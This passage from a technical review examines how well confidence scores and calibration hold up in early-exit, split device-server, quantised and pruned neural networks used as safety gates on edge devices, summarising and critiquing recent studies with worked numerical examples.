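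Without calibration, the exit kept too many images on the device, and its accuracy on them fell short of the target. The researchers divided the test images into batches of 512 and counted an "outage" when the device's accuracy in a batch was below the target. At a target of about 0.875, the outage probability was close to 0.4. Temperature scaling kept it at zero for all targets up to about that level. However, 7,000 test images make only 13 full batches. Even if the true outage rate were 20%, all 13 would meet the target about one time in 18.

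A batch also counted as a missed deadline if it took too long or if the combined accuracy of device and server was below the target. At a target accuracy of 0.85, the uncalibrated network missed the deadline for at least 70% of batches, however long the deadline was. The calibrated network missed as few as about 10%. Adding a second exit made the uncalibrated network worse, because it could then accept a wrong answer at either exit. At a target of 0.75, calibration was unnecessary, and the uncalibrated network sometimes did better because it sent fewer images to the server. The device times came from published measurements of an Intel i7 processor, so they may not apply to a phone.

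With one exit, raising the threshold until the device was actually right 85% of the time would have worked almost as well as calibration. Calibration is more convenient when there are several exits, because the same threshold corresponds to roughly the same accuracy at each one.

Overconfidence is harder to correct without labels. *SplitEE* (Bajpai, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) uses confidence as a substitute for accuracy when choosing where to split a language classifier. Its algorithm tries different layers and favours those with high confidence and low resource use. On five text datasets, it cut resource use by more than half and lost less than 2% in accuracy. But a shallow exit that uses few resources and is badly overconfident would also score well, and without labels, the algorithm could not detect the exit's errors.

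### Blurred and noisy images

An exit calibrated on clean images can still be overconfident on distorted ones. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021), in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, added three exits to MobileNetV2, a network designed for small devices, and trained it on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. They then trained two more sets of exits, one with blurred images and one with noisy images, without changing the shared layers. They calibrated each set on its own type of image. A small classifier identifies the type of distortion and selects the matching exits.

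With a threshold of 0.8, the blur-trained exits kept more blurred images on the device than the clean-trained exits did, at every level except the heaviest. At the heaviest level, the clean-trained exits kept more images but got more of them wrong. These are the images for which a clean-trained exit most needs help, and temperature scaling on clean images did not make it ask for enough. The third blur-trained exit stayed more than 80% accurate at every level of blur. (The first exit in each network rarely had enough confidence to classify anything.)

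The accuracy tests used each set of exits separately, so they don't count mistakes by the distortion classifier. They also cover only blur and noise, one at a time. Heavy rain could distort an image in a way that matches none of the three sets.

Distance to the server greatly affected the delay. The researchers used a computer in Rio de Janeiro with a powerful graphics card as the device, and rented servers in São Paulo, California and Paris. The average time per image could be less than 0.3 seconds with the São Paulo server and more than 3 seconds with the Paris one. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and 42 metres in 3 seconds.

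### Laplace approximation at each exit

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a correction that depends on the input's features. It treats each exit's last-layer weights as uncertain and keeps all other weights fixed.

Training finds the most probable value of each weight. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around that value, which is narrower the more sharply the log-probability curves there. For a single weight, the variance is 1 divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 10,000 gives 0.01. Engineers can calculate the Gaussian after training, without changing the network.

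For an input with features *φ*, each random sample of the logits is

*z* = *Wφ* + √(*φ*ᵀ*Vφ*) · *Lg*

*Wφ* gives the ordinary logits, *V* and *L* are fixed matrices calculated from the training data, and *g* is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The square root is a single number for each input, and it is large when the features point in a direction the training data provided little information about. The products *Lg* do not depend on the input, so engineers can calculate and store 50 of them in advance. The device then multiplies each by the square root, adds the ordinary logits and averages the 50 softmax outputs.

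Meronen and colleagues calculate that this adds 0.1–0.4% to the network's arithmetic on CIFAR-100 and 0.06–0.16% on ImageNet. Fifty dropout samples in the last layer would add 3–9% on CIFAR-100 and 4–10% on ImageNet. These figures count operations and don't include memory use or running time on a device. Each exit also needs its own *V*, which alone has about 160,000 numbers, or 640 KB in FP32, for an exit with 400 features.

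The second part of the method pools the predictions from all the exits reached so far, weighting each in proportion to the computation needed to reach it. In the smallest CIFAR-100 network, the first three exits have weights of 14.5%, 30.3% and 55.2%. If their probabilities for "tiger" are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, the pooled probability is 0.74. With a threshold of 0.8, the network would stop at the third exit if it used only that exit's prediction, but with pooling it continues to the next layers. Pooling adds almost no computation because the device has already calculated these predictions.

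The table gives the ECE for the smallest and largest networks on each dataset, averaged over a range of computing budgets.

| Method | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Laplace and temperature scaling | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
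| Pooling and temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| All three | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.032 |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement comes from temperature scaling and pooling. Adding the Laplace approximation to temperature scaling helped the small network slightly and made the large one worse. On ImageNet, the small network was already well calibrated, and the full method almost tripled its ECE. The Laplace approximation seems to help the large ImageNet network, but the comparison may be unfair to temperature scaling because the search covered only ten temperatures, and the nearest alternatives to 1 were 0.7 and 1.3. A finer search might have reduced temperature scaling's ECE of 0.050.

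The full method also raised accuracy at the same computing budget, by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 to 0.5 on ImageNet. To measure how much of the gain came from better decisions about when to stop, the researchers combined the new stopping decisions with the old predictions. For the large CIFAR-100 network, this gave 0.36 of the 0.98-point gain. Most of the rest presumably came from pooling the predictions.

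All of these tests used clean photographs of known classes. Meronen and colleagues did not test whether treating the weights as uncertain helps detect unfamiliar inputs, which is the main reason to do it. They tried entropy and variance as exit scores, but ordinary confidence worked better.

Saving computation and preventing errors can also require different scores. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that an input should stop at an exit if that exit is right or if every later exit would also be wrong. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the average ECE of the exits from 0.21 to 0.02, but raised the AUROC for separating inputs that should stop from those that should continue only from 0.82 to 0.83. A small extra network trained for this decision reached an AUROC of 0.86 despite an ECE of 0.15, and gave better accuracy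 for the same computation.

Exiting early when later layers would not correct a wrong answer is a sensible way to save energy, but a high score can then accompany a wrong answer. If a car used the score as a safety check, it could act on that answer. A system with this kind of exit needs a separate score to decide whether an answer is safe to use.

### When the server is late

*UniExit* (Guan, Ouyang and Zhang, 2026) keeps computing on the device in case a better answer from the server arrives too late to use. In its split test, a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, runs the first half of an image classifier and uploads the features. The device then keeps running the network while the server works on the same image. If the server's answer has not arrived by the deadline, the system returns the device's answer.

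More than 95% of requests met their deadlines for every network, dataset and level of feature compression tested. This figure presumably includes answers from the device, since their purpose is to meet the deadline. Guan and colleagues do not report how often the system used the device's answers or how accurate the answers were in the split test. A system could therefore meet 97% of its deadlines while rarely using the server's answer.

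UniExit uses the predicted delay, not confidence, to decide whether to continue, so late answers can affect easy and difficult images alike. In a system that sends only uncertain inputs, late answers affect only difficult images. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy is at stake in a system with a similar gate but two separate image classifiers, a small one on the device and a large one on the server. If the server refuses a request, the system uses the device's answer.

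On ordinary images, the device's classifier was 74.25% accurate and the server's was 90.81% accurate. The gate sent 45.99% of the images to the server, and the combined system was 89.83% accurate. The server doesn't change the answers for images kept on the device, so the gain of 15.58 percentage points over the device alone comes entirely from the images that were sent. On those images, the server was therefore about 34 points more accurate than the device (15.58 / 0.4599), and the device's accuracy was between 44% and 66%.

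If one in ten of these requests fails at random, overall accuracy drops by only 1.6 points, to 88.3%, but the entire loss comes from the 4.6% of images whose requests failed. For those images, the system uses an answer that is wrong at least a third of the time. If the connection fails completely, this happens to all 46% of the images that the gate would have sent.

Requests are also unlikely to fail at random. Fog can make many cameras uncertain at once, and their requests then compete for the same server. Gu and colleagues' server handles about 36.5 images per second. If its devices process 50 images per second in total and send 46% of them, the server receives 23 per second. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and service times, the average wait is

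wait = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))

where *λ* is the number of images arriving per second and *μ* the number that the server can handle. The wait is about 47 milliseconds at 23 images per second. If fog raises the share sent to 69%, the server receives 34.5 per second and the wait rises to about 470 milliseconds. Half as many requests again make the wait ten times longer. Real service times vary less than this model assumes, so actual waits would be shorter, but they would still rise steeply near the server's limit.

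When the server times out, an app that sorts photographs can reasonably use the device's answer, but a safety system that does so is acting on a prediction its gate has already rejected, with no new evidence that the prediction is right. A safety gate therefore needs a fallback that works offline, such as slowing the car down or telling a patient that the reading is inconclusive. The fallback also has to start early enough, so a car that needs two seconds to slow down cannot spend those two seconds waiting for the server.

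Split systems also need a way to reject low-confidence answers from the server. The system in the study of distorted images could not abstain. If the server's confidence was also below the threshold, the system returned the most confident answer from any exit.

Even an offline fallback can miss its deadline, because devices slow down when they get hot or run other programs. Guan and colleagues tested image classifiers that ran entirely on a device while its processor speed changed. Between 5.6% and 7.1% of requests were late. Allowing extra time when the speed was unstable cut this to between 1.4% and 2.4%.

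### Bayesian networks on two processors

When a Bayesian network is split, the device and server may have to share the work of sampling. If the layers on the device are Bayesian, each sample produces different features, and the device has to send them all. With the 65,536-byte features from the earlier example, 20 samples would take about 0.56 seconds to send over the same Wi-Fi link. Keeping the device's layers fixed is much faster, because the device sends only one set of features and the server does all the sampling.

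Sampling only on the server leaves uncertainty about the device's layers out of the estimate. If those layers turn an unfamiliar object into the same features as a pedestrian, the server cannot distinguish the two. Its samples will show the same amount of disagreement for both, however many it draws.

The device must also decide to send the input before the server can do any sampling. If an ordinary exit is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, the device keeps the image and the server's Bayesian layers never process it, so improving the server's estimate cannot correct the error. The Laplace approximation at the device's own exit does affect the decision to send, though it still treats the earlier layers as certain.

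Compressing the features can change the uncertainty estimate even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose an unfamiliar image has two features, 3.0 and 0.2. The second is usually zero in the training data, so the model is very uncertain about its effect. If *V* has the values 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the square root in the Laplace formula is

√(0.01 × 3.0² + 4 × 0.2²) = 0.5

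If the device rounds the features to the nearest 0.5 before sending them, they become 3.0 and 0, and the result falls to 0.3. The server's logits now vary 40% less, because rounding removed the evidence that the image was unusual. But if the second feature were 0.3, rounding would change it to 0.5 and raise the result from 0.67 to 1.04.

Learned compression could have a similar weakness. Some systems train a small network to compress the features and another to restore them on the server. If engineers train both only on familiar images, the training does not reward preserving details that appear only in unfamiliar ones.

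A literature search found no measurements of how splitting a Bayesian network, or compressing the features it sends, affects its uncertainty estimates. In the closest studies, Meronen and colleagues tested last-layer estimates in networks that ran on one processor, and Guan and colleagues tested compressed features but reported only whether the answers were on time. Researchers could run the same familiar and unfamiliar images through a split network with and without compression, then compare the AUROC and the share of each group that a fixed threshold accepts.

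## Quantised and pruned vision models facing unfamiliar images

An edge device often runs a single ordinary image classifier, quantised or pruned to fit, with a safety gate that checks the model's confidence. On changed or unfamiliar images, the compressed model may make more errors than the original, and its confidence may stay high when it is wrong or when the object belongs to none of its classes. Researchers use "OOD robustness" to mean both accuracy on changed images and the ability to detect them. The gate can still work with a somewhat less accurate model if the new errors come with low confidence, but it cannot catch confident errors.

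### Early results on small networks

Rounding adds noise to a network's logits, and the predicted class changes when the noise is larger than the gap between the top two. Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, found that low-confidence predictions therefore change first, and many of these were already wrong. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 40% confidence, 60 of them are wrong. If rounding changes 20 of the 100, about eight right answers become wrong, and a few wrong ones may become right. Accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while many answers change, which is why Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, compare a mammography model's outputs before and after rounding. When Xia and colleagues reduced precision further, confident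 predictions changed too, and accuracy dropped much faster.

They also pointed out that training methods for reducing overconfidence could make a network's accuracy more vulnerable to rounding. An overconfident network has wide gaps between its logits, so rounding changes fewer of its answers. Temperature scaling avoids this conflict because engineers can apply it after training.

Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, quantised three networks designed for mobile devices and found that calibration worsened along with accuracy, most of all with 4-bit activations. On CIFAR-100, MobileOne had the best calibration in FP32 but became very poorly calibrated after quantisation. Temperature scaling corrected the calibration of most networks, but not of MobileOne with 4-bit weights. On images of colorectal tissue, every network with 4-bit weights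 and activations did badly, even after scaling.

### How a vision-language model classifies

The largest study of compression and reliability concerns vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and captions. CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. To classify a photograph, the device compares its embedding *u* with the embedding *v*ₖ of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

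*p*ₖ = exp(*s* · cos(*u*, *v*ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s* · cos(*u*, *v*ⱼ))

The logit scale *s* is a constant learned in training. It has to be large because the cosines are close together. If *s* is 100 and three classes have cosines of 0.280, 0.260 and 0.250, the confidence in the best class is 0.84. If rounding changes the cosines to 0.270, 0.260 and 0.252, the predicted class stays the same but the confidence falls to 0.65. A shift of 0.01 in a single cosine is enough to move an image across most thresholds.

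Rounding both encoders adds more error than rounding one. If the rounded embeddings are *u* + *a* and *v* + *b*, their product is

(*u* + *a*)·(*v* + *b*) = *u*·*v* + *a*·*v* + *u*·*b* + *a*·*b*

If the text embedding is exact, *b* is zero and the last two terms disappear. The text error is the same for every image, so an error in the embedding for "dog" could raise or lower the dog score throughout a test set, and averaging over many images would not remove it.

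Image and text embeddings usually occupy separate regions, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that shifting the embeddings to close this gap before rounding them made the model's answers much more robust. Minimising the gap between the rounded embeddings worked better than minimising it between the original ones, because the rounding errors did not always average zero.

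If a device has a fixed list of classes, engineers can avoid the text error by computing the text embeddings once in FP32 and storing them. Embeddings of 512 numbers for 1,000 classes take up about 2 MB.

### What changed in 700,000 evaluation runs

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models. Half of the methods rounded a finished model, and half trained it further with the rounding simulated. They quantised weights to 8, 6 or 4 bits and activations to 8 bits (W8A8, W6A8 and W4A8), in either the image encoder alone or both encoders. With repeats, this gave about 8,640 compressed models and more than 700,000 evaluation runs.

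**Calibration.** The ECE fell in nearly 40% of the W8A8 runs, and in 8.5% accuracy improved too. Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated, while the ECE of models trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection from the web, rose by 49%. Rounding the text encoder without further training raised the ECE by 98%, which would take the original models' average from 6.9% to 13.7%. Further training with simulated rounding prevented most of this damage and lowered the ECE by 5% overall.

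The 49% and 98% increases come only from "successful" runs, in which accuracy fell by at most 2% in relative terms. An engineer could therefore accept a compressed model because its accuracy had barely changed, even though its calibration error had nearly doubled.

Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise improved some models by reducing their overconfidence, but their diagrams show that the models trained on selected data were underconfident before rounding. Noise that only lowered confidence would have made those models worse, so the improvement needs another explanation.

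Among the successful W8A8 runs, the average AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images changed by between −3.4% and +0.8% for nine of the ten models, depending on the method. The tenth, ConvNeXt, seemed to improve by up to 18.3%. Scores that use text descriptions generally separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence did.

Over all runs and precisions, accuracy and AUROC were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.994), but failed models could produce much of this correlation by themselves, so it does not justify checking accuracy and skipping the OOD test. When a model collapses, its accuracy falls by nearly 100%, and an AUROC of 0.9 falls to 0.5, a drop of 44%. A line through such cases has a slope of about 0.44, close to the reported slope of 0.428. The line is inaccurate for small changes. It predicts that AUROC will fall by less than 1% when accuracy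 falls by 2%, yet some of the AUROC averages for successful runs fell by more than 3%.

Among successful runs, robustness to artificially corrupted images improved by an average of 8.9%. The test used small CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur, or altered brightness or contrast, at the third of five severity levels.

Accuracy fell slightly under natural changes, tested with sketches, artistic versions of objects and photographs chosen to be difficult. These images have clear outlines and little noise but differ in style or detail from the model's usual inputs.

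**Misleading backgrounds.** Compressed models relied more on cues that often accompany an object, such as snow behind a wolf. The researchers measured the gap between accuracy on animals in common surroundings and in unusual ones, as a share of accuracy in common surroundings. A model that is right 80% of the time in common surroundings and 60% in unusual ones has a gap of 25%. Simple rounding widened the gap by 2.6 percentage points at W8A8 and by 12.5 at W4A8. In the example, a 12.5-point increase would lower accuracy in unusual surroundings to 50%. A familiar background could also keep the model's confidence high when it is wrong, so a gate would accept the error.

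The most reliable method first rotates the activations, which spreads an outlier over many values. For instance, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value and so allows steps half as wide. The weights absorb the opposite rotation, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. With learned step sizes, this method never lost more than 5% of a model's accuracy, whereas simple rounding lost more than that in 62% of tests. It left the background gap almost unchanged at W8A8 and W6A8, but widened it by 4 points at W4A8.

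### Losing the fine detail

Bouguerra and colleagues attribute most of these results to rounding, which harms fine detail in the image features more than broad differences. They used singular value decomposition to split the features into directions, ordered from most to least variation. The first directions carry broad differences, such as overall shape, and the later ones carry finer detail. Rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every direction, so it does the most harm to the later ones, where the features vary least.

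If the quantisation step is 0.1, the rounding error has a variance of 0.1² / 12, or about 0.0008. Along a direction where the features have a standard deviation of 1, the signal's variance is 1,200 times that of the rounding error. Where the standard deviation is 0.02, the signal's variance is only about half that of the error, and the model can make little use of the signal.

A model that depends less on fine detail should be less affected by noise or blur, which mainly alter that detail. It should also be worse at recognising sketches, or at telling a wolf from a dog when the background is misleading. Measurements on one CLIP model fit this account. The quantised versions classified more accurately than the original when each used only its eight strongest directions, and less accurately when each used only the directions beyond the 64th.

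The mechanism is plausible, but these measurements do not establish that it caused the changes in OOD detection or robustness. A more direct test would be to delete the weak directions from the original model without rounding anything. If the explanation is right, the resulting model should also be better at noisy images and worse at sketches than the original.

### How far the favourable results go

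The 2% limit on accuracy loss is reasonable, since no sensible team would release a compressed model that had lost a tenth of its accuracy. But only 74,550 of the 155,520 OOD results at W8A8 (48%) came from models that met the limit, and at W4A8 only 18,168 (12%) did. Without the limit, the smaller CLIP model trained on LAION lost 20–25% of its AUROC under several methods with 4-bit weights, which would turn 0.90 into about 0.70. A larger CLIP model trained on the same data lost only 1–5%.

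The limit may also have produced part of ConvNeXt's improvement. Over all W8A8 runs, its average AUROC changed by between −2.6% and +0.1%, depending on the method. Among the successful runs, it rose by 2.5–18.3%. The limit applies to each test separately, so the successful runs may come mostly from datasets where detection is easy. If the researchers compared the average of those runs with the original model's average over all datasets, the AUROC would appear to rise even if rounding had changed nothing. Comparing each compressed model with its original on the same pair of datasets would show whether this happened.

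After the researchers adjusted the logit scale of the fully quantised models on a small set of captioned images, the models' average ECE was 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The originals did not receive this adjustment, a form of temperature scaling, and might have reached 1.1% with it too. The result therefore shows that engineers can correct the confidence scale after quantisation, but not that quantisation itself improves calibration. The correction also depends on which captioned images are used, since a carefully selected set preserved calibration better than noisier ones, although accuracy was about the same with each.

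All of these models ran in simulation. The software rounded each value, converted it back to floating point and continued at full precision. This reproduces the main rounding error but not chip-specific effects such as overflow or merged layers. The final projection layer of each encoder also stayed unrounded. When the researchers ran a smaller CLIP model with a real 8-bit software library on a graphics card, it used half the memory but took 81 milliseconds per batch instead of 20, because the library kept converting the weights back. A phone with proper integer arithmetic should be faster, but its confidence scores could differ from the simulated ones.

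### Accuracy on corrupted images and sketches

Studies of ordinary classifiers give a less favourable picture of corrupted images. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, analysed a linear model with *h* outputs and weights between −*a* and *a*. With *n* bits, each rounding error has a variance of *a*² / (3(2ⁿ − 1)²), and the average squared error of the outputs rises by

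*h* · *a*² / (3(2ⁿ − 1)²) · (*V*ₓ + *V*_δ)

Here *V*ₓ is the total variance of the clean inputs and *V*_δ that of the corruption. The published formula has an extra factor, the number of inputs, because of an algebra error, but this does not change the effect of the number of bits. Going from eight bits to four multiplies the increase by 289, while a corruption with half the variance of the clean inputs multiplies it by 1.5. Rounding therefore harms clean images too, and corruption adds to the harm. The analysis assumes that the corruption is random and independent of the image, which fits sensor noise better than fog.

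Real networks follow the formula only roughly. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, the vision transformer ViT-B was 55.5% accurate in FP32 at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 54.2% at W8A8, 47.7% at W6A6, 48.0% at W4A4 and 27.8% at W3A3. The 4-bit model did slightly better than the 6-bit model because Deng and colleagues used a newer rounding method for it.

In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) trace much of the extra loss to narrower margins between classes. Suppose the best logit leads the next by 2.0 on a clear picture and by 0.3 in fog. A rounding error of 0.4 leaves the clear picture's label unchanged but can change the foggy one's, so errors of the same size change more labels in fog. Engineers also set the ranges for rounding activations on clean images, and those ranges then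 stay fixed. In the paper's 6-bit model, corruption made the activations use less of those ranges, and a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit of resolution.

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights in four bits and left the activations unrounded. Their main examples use DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet and on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For the sketch test, they trained the model on the other three styles.

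| Model and images | FP32 | 4-bit weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, ordinary ImageNet | 79.85% | 78.94% | −0.91 |
| DeiT-S, altered contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | −5.62 |
| DeiT-S, Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | −4.30 |
| DeiT-S, familiar PACS styles | 96.38% | 96.38% | 0 |
| DeiT-S, PACS sketches | 68.59% | 64.57% | −4.02 |
| ResNet-50, PACS sketches | 72.46% | 72.42% | −0.04 |

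A test on familiar images would have missed almost all of this damage. However, the large losses are the worst cases, which Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem. The reassuring ResNet-50 result is little evidence of how a 4-bit ResNet would perform, because that model's file was 90.03 MB both before and after quantisation. The software had evidently left almost all of its weights unchanged.

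The proposed repair freezes the quantised network and trains a small correction to its last layer. It recovered 1.17 of the 4.02 percentage points of accuracy lost on sketches and 2.68 of the 5.62 lost on altered contrast. For ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on one type of noise from 19.68% to 27.04%, compared with 19.83% for the unquantised model. Quantisation had lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points in that test, so most of the gain must have come from the additional training. The same correction might have helped the unquantised model just as much.

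Bouguerra and colleagues reported an 8.9% gain, in apparent contrast to the 4.30-point loss on noisy images, but they used an easier test, with ten classes instead of 1,000 and milder corruption. Their gain also covers only models that had kept their accuracy. Many of those models had been trained with simulated rounding, which lets a network learn to rely on features that survive rounding. For a 4-bit model rounded without further training, *Recti-Q* is the better guide.

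Compression does not always add failures. *LoopQ* (2026) tested robot-control models on the same disturbed tasks before and after quantisation. When two of the models were quantised with general-purpose 4-bit methods, only 3 of 56 comparisons showed a significant change, about as many as expected by chance. But one method designed for robot-control models lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points when the camera's viewpoint changed. Most failures on disturbed tasks predated quantisation, as the original models were already much less successful on them than on undisturbed tasks.

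### Detecting what the model gets wrong

How a gate handles errors depends on the model's confidence in them, which these accuracy figures don't measure. Of 10,000 photographs with altered contrast, the original DeiT-S would classify 3,946 correctly and the 4-bit version 3,384. If the 562 additional errors all had low confidence, the gate would send them to the fallback, making the system less useful but no less safe. The system would act on any that had high confidence.

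The narrow-margin explanation gives some reason for optimism at eight bits. Quantisation mostly changes labels that had a close rival class, and a strict gate would have rejected many of these images anyway. The argument is weaker at three or four bits, where confident predictions also start to change. It also doesn't cover objects of unknown classes, because the model has no correct label for them.

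In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantised small vision transformers without further training and used softmax confidence to separate ImageNet photographs from six sets of unfamiliar images. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, with unfamiliar images as the positive class. Random guessing would score about 0.175.

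The models were fairly stable at eight and six bits, but at W4A4 the area fell by 0.095 to 0.192 on average. The largest loss was for a DeiT3 transformer first trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes. Its accuracy on familiar photographs also fell, from 82.7% to 65.3%. A DeiT3 trained only on the usual 1,000 classes lost 0.120. ViT also lost more with the larger collection (0.150) than without it (0.095). One of the unfamiliar sets consists of pictures from ImageNet-22k, so the models trained on that collection had an advantage on it because they had already seen those classes.

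Kuang and Wong conclude that training on very large datasets may make detection of unfamiliar images more fragile when models are quantised to four bits. The two DeiT3 versions also differed in how the training altered and mixed the images, so dataset size may not be the only cause. In the ViT pair, only the data and the total training time differed.

Calibration on familiar images was a poor guide to how well a model detected unfamiliar ones. ViT with the larger collection had the lowest negative log-likelihood of the four models compared on familiar photographs, at every precision, yet its detection measure fell by 0.150. At eight bits, a model's probabilities could also change with little loss of accuracy. The DeiT3 model that lost most at four bits lost only 0.1 points of accuracy at W8A8, but its negative log-likelihood rose by 12%. At W6A6, it lost 1.3 points of accuracy and its negative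 log-likelihood rose by 37%.

These results broadly agree with those for vision-language models. Eight-bit quantisation usually preserves OOD detection, while four-bit quantisation often worsens both detection and accuracy. The results do not show whether a fixed threshold still works after quantisation, because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores. The original model may also have been a poor detector, like the microcontroller network that was more confident about clothing than about digits.

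Some systems try to recover lost accuracy by adapting the model while it runs. Cha and colleagues' method tracks the average and spread of activations in recent images and moves them back towards their values on clean training images. On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of every quantised version of ViT-B they tested by more than six points. However, the correction changes the confidence scores, so a threshold set beforehand may no longer give the same risk. If a camera sees many unfamiliar objects in a row, the correction could also make their activations resemble those of familiar ones. Engineers should test the threshold with the adaptation switched on, using unknown objects as well as fog and noise.

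### Pruning and calibration

Removing weights can improve calibration. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned several image classifiers by up to 70% and tested them on CIFAR-10 in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. When they removed individual weights, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than in the unpruned models at every level of pruning. When they removed whole filters or channels, ECE was similar or lower until they removed 40–50%, and only slightly higher after that.

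Part of the improvement could come from extra training, because the pruned networks trained for another 40 passes through the data and the originals apparently did not. Giving an original network the same additional training would show how much of the change came from pruning. The most consistent improvement came from removing individual weights, which rarely makes a network run faster on a device.

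Whether pruning improves or worsens calibration can depend on the method. In *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023) pruned a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100. Removing half of the network with the HRank method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 35%, from 12.6% to about 8.2%, while accuracy fell by about 2%. With two other methods, accuracy dropped and the ECE rose steeply once they had removed about a quarter of the network. Removing 70% with HRank cut the ECE by 77%, but accuracy fell too. The network's confidence then matched its accuracy more closely, which helps a gate, but the gate would have fewer correct answers to accept.

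Corrupting the images did far more harm than pruning the networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy fell from more than 90% on clean images to less than 55% at the highest severity, and the ECE rose to more than five times its clean-image value. Pruned and original networks deteriorated by similar amounts, except for one heavily pruned network that lost more accuracy. Pruning therefore preserved the original networks' overconfidence on corrupted images as well as their accuracy. Mitra and colleagues left the detection of unfamiliar objects to future work, so the lower ECE they reported on clean photographs is not evidence that a pruned network would reject such objects.

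## Language models run locally at four bits

Four-bit rounding often made the vision models' confidence scores unusable, though eight-bit rounding usually did not. Language models on phones and laptops ordinarily run at four bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB with 16-bit weights, which is more memory than most phones have, but only about 4 GB with 4-bit weights. Fewer bits also make the model faster, because the processor must read almost all the weights from memory to generate each token (a word or part of a word).

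*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports that most people who use llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, run quantised versions. In *Fog Computing and Large Language Models* (2026), the model tested on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, could not practically run without quantisation. A large model stored at few bits can also predict text better than a small one that uses more bits and takes up similar memory. In *Nexus* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters at three bits (860 MB) had a perplexity, or prediction error, of 12.9, against 16.9 for one with 360 million parameters at 16 bits (724 MB).

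Some proposed uses are risky. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026), for example, describes 4-bit models that run on phones to support mental health decisions.

### Reading confidence from a language model

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for an answer from A to D, software can apply a softmax to the logits of those four letters and use the largest probability as the confidence. This ignores any probability on other tokens. For example, if A has probability 0.34 and the other three letters have 0.16 between them, the confidence in A is 0.68, even though half of the probability is on tokens that are not answers.

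For a written answer, the model's probability is a product over its tokens:

*p*(answer) = Πᵢ *p*(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Long answers therefore get low probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead, which gives both answers the same score. They can also compute the entropy over the options or tokens, as they would for an image classifier.

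A device can estimate uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities by running the same question several times, with random sampling or reworded prompts, and measuring how many answers match. With free text, it first has to group the answers by meaning. A model can also output its confidence in words, but *I-CALM* (2026) notes that this stated confidence depends on the wording of the prompt and can differ from the model's internal probabilities.

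### Early measurements

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested models from four families on six sets of commonsense questions after rounding their weights to four bits. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the average probability of the correct answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points in models with about 7 billion parameters. Average confidence in the chosen answer changed by at most 0.3 points.

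That confidence was already a poor guide before rounding. Mistral-7B was right 61% of the time, but its average confidence was 97%. Its confidence averaged 95% on wrong answers, and therefore about 98% on right ones, so a gate had little basis for separating them.

Proskurina and colleagues found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model was unsure, much as Xia and colleagues had found with image classifiers. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also reports mostly small changes in confidence, with larger drops for some combinations of model and task. For example, a 4-bit LLaMA-2-7B lost 11% and 13% of its confidence on two datasets.

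### Small models and the order of the options

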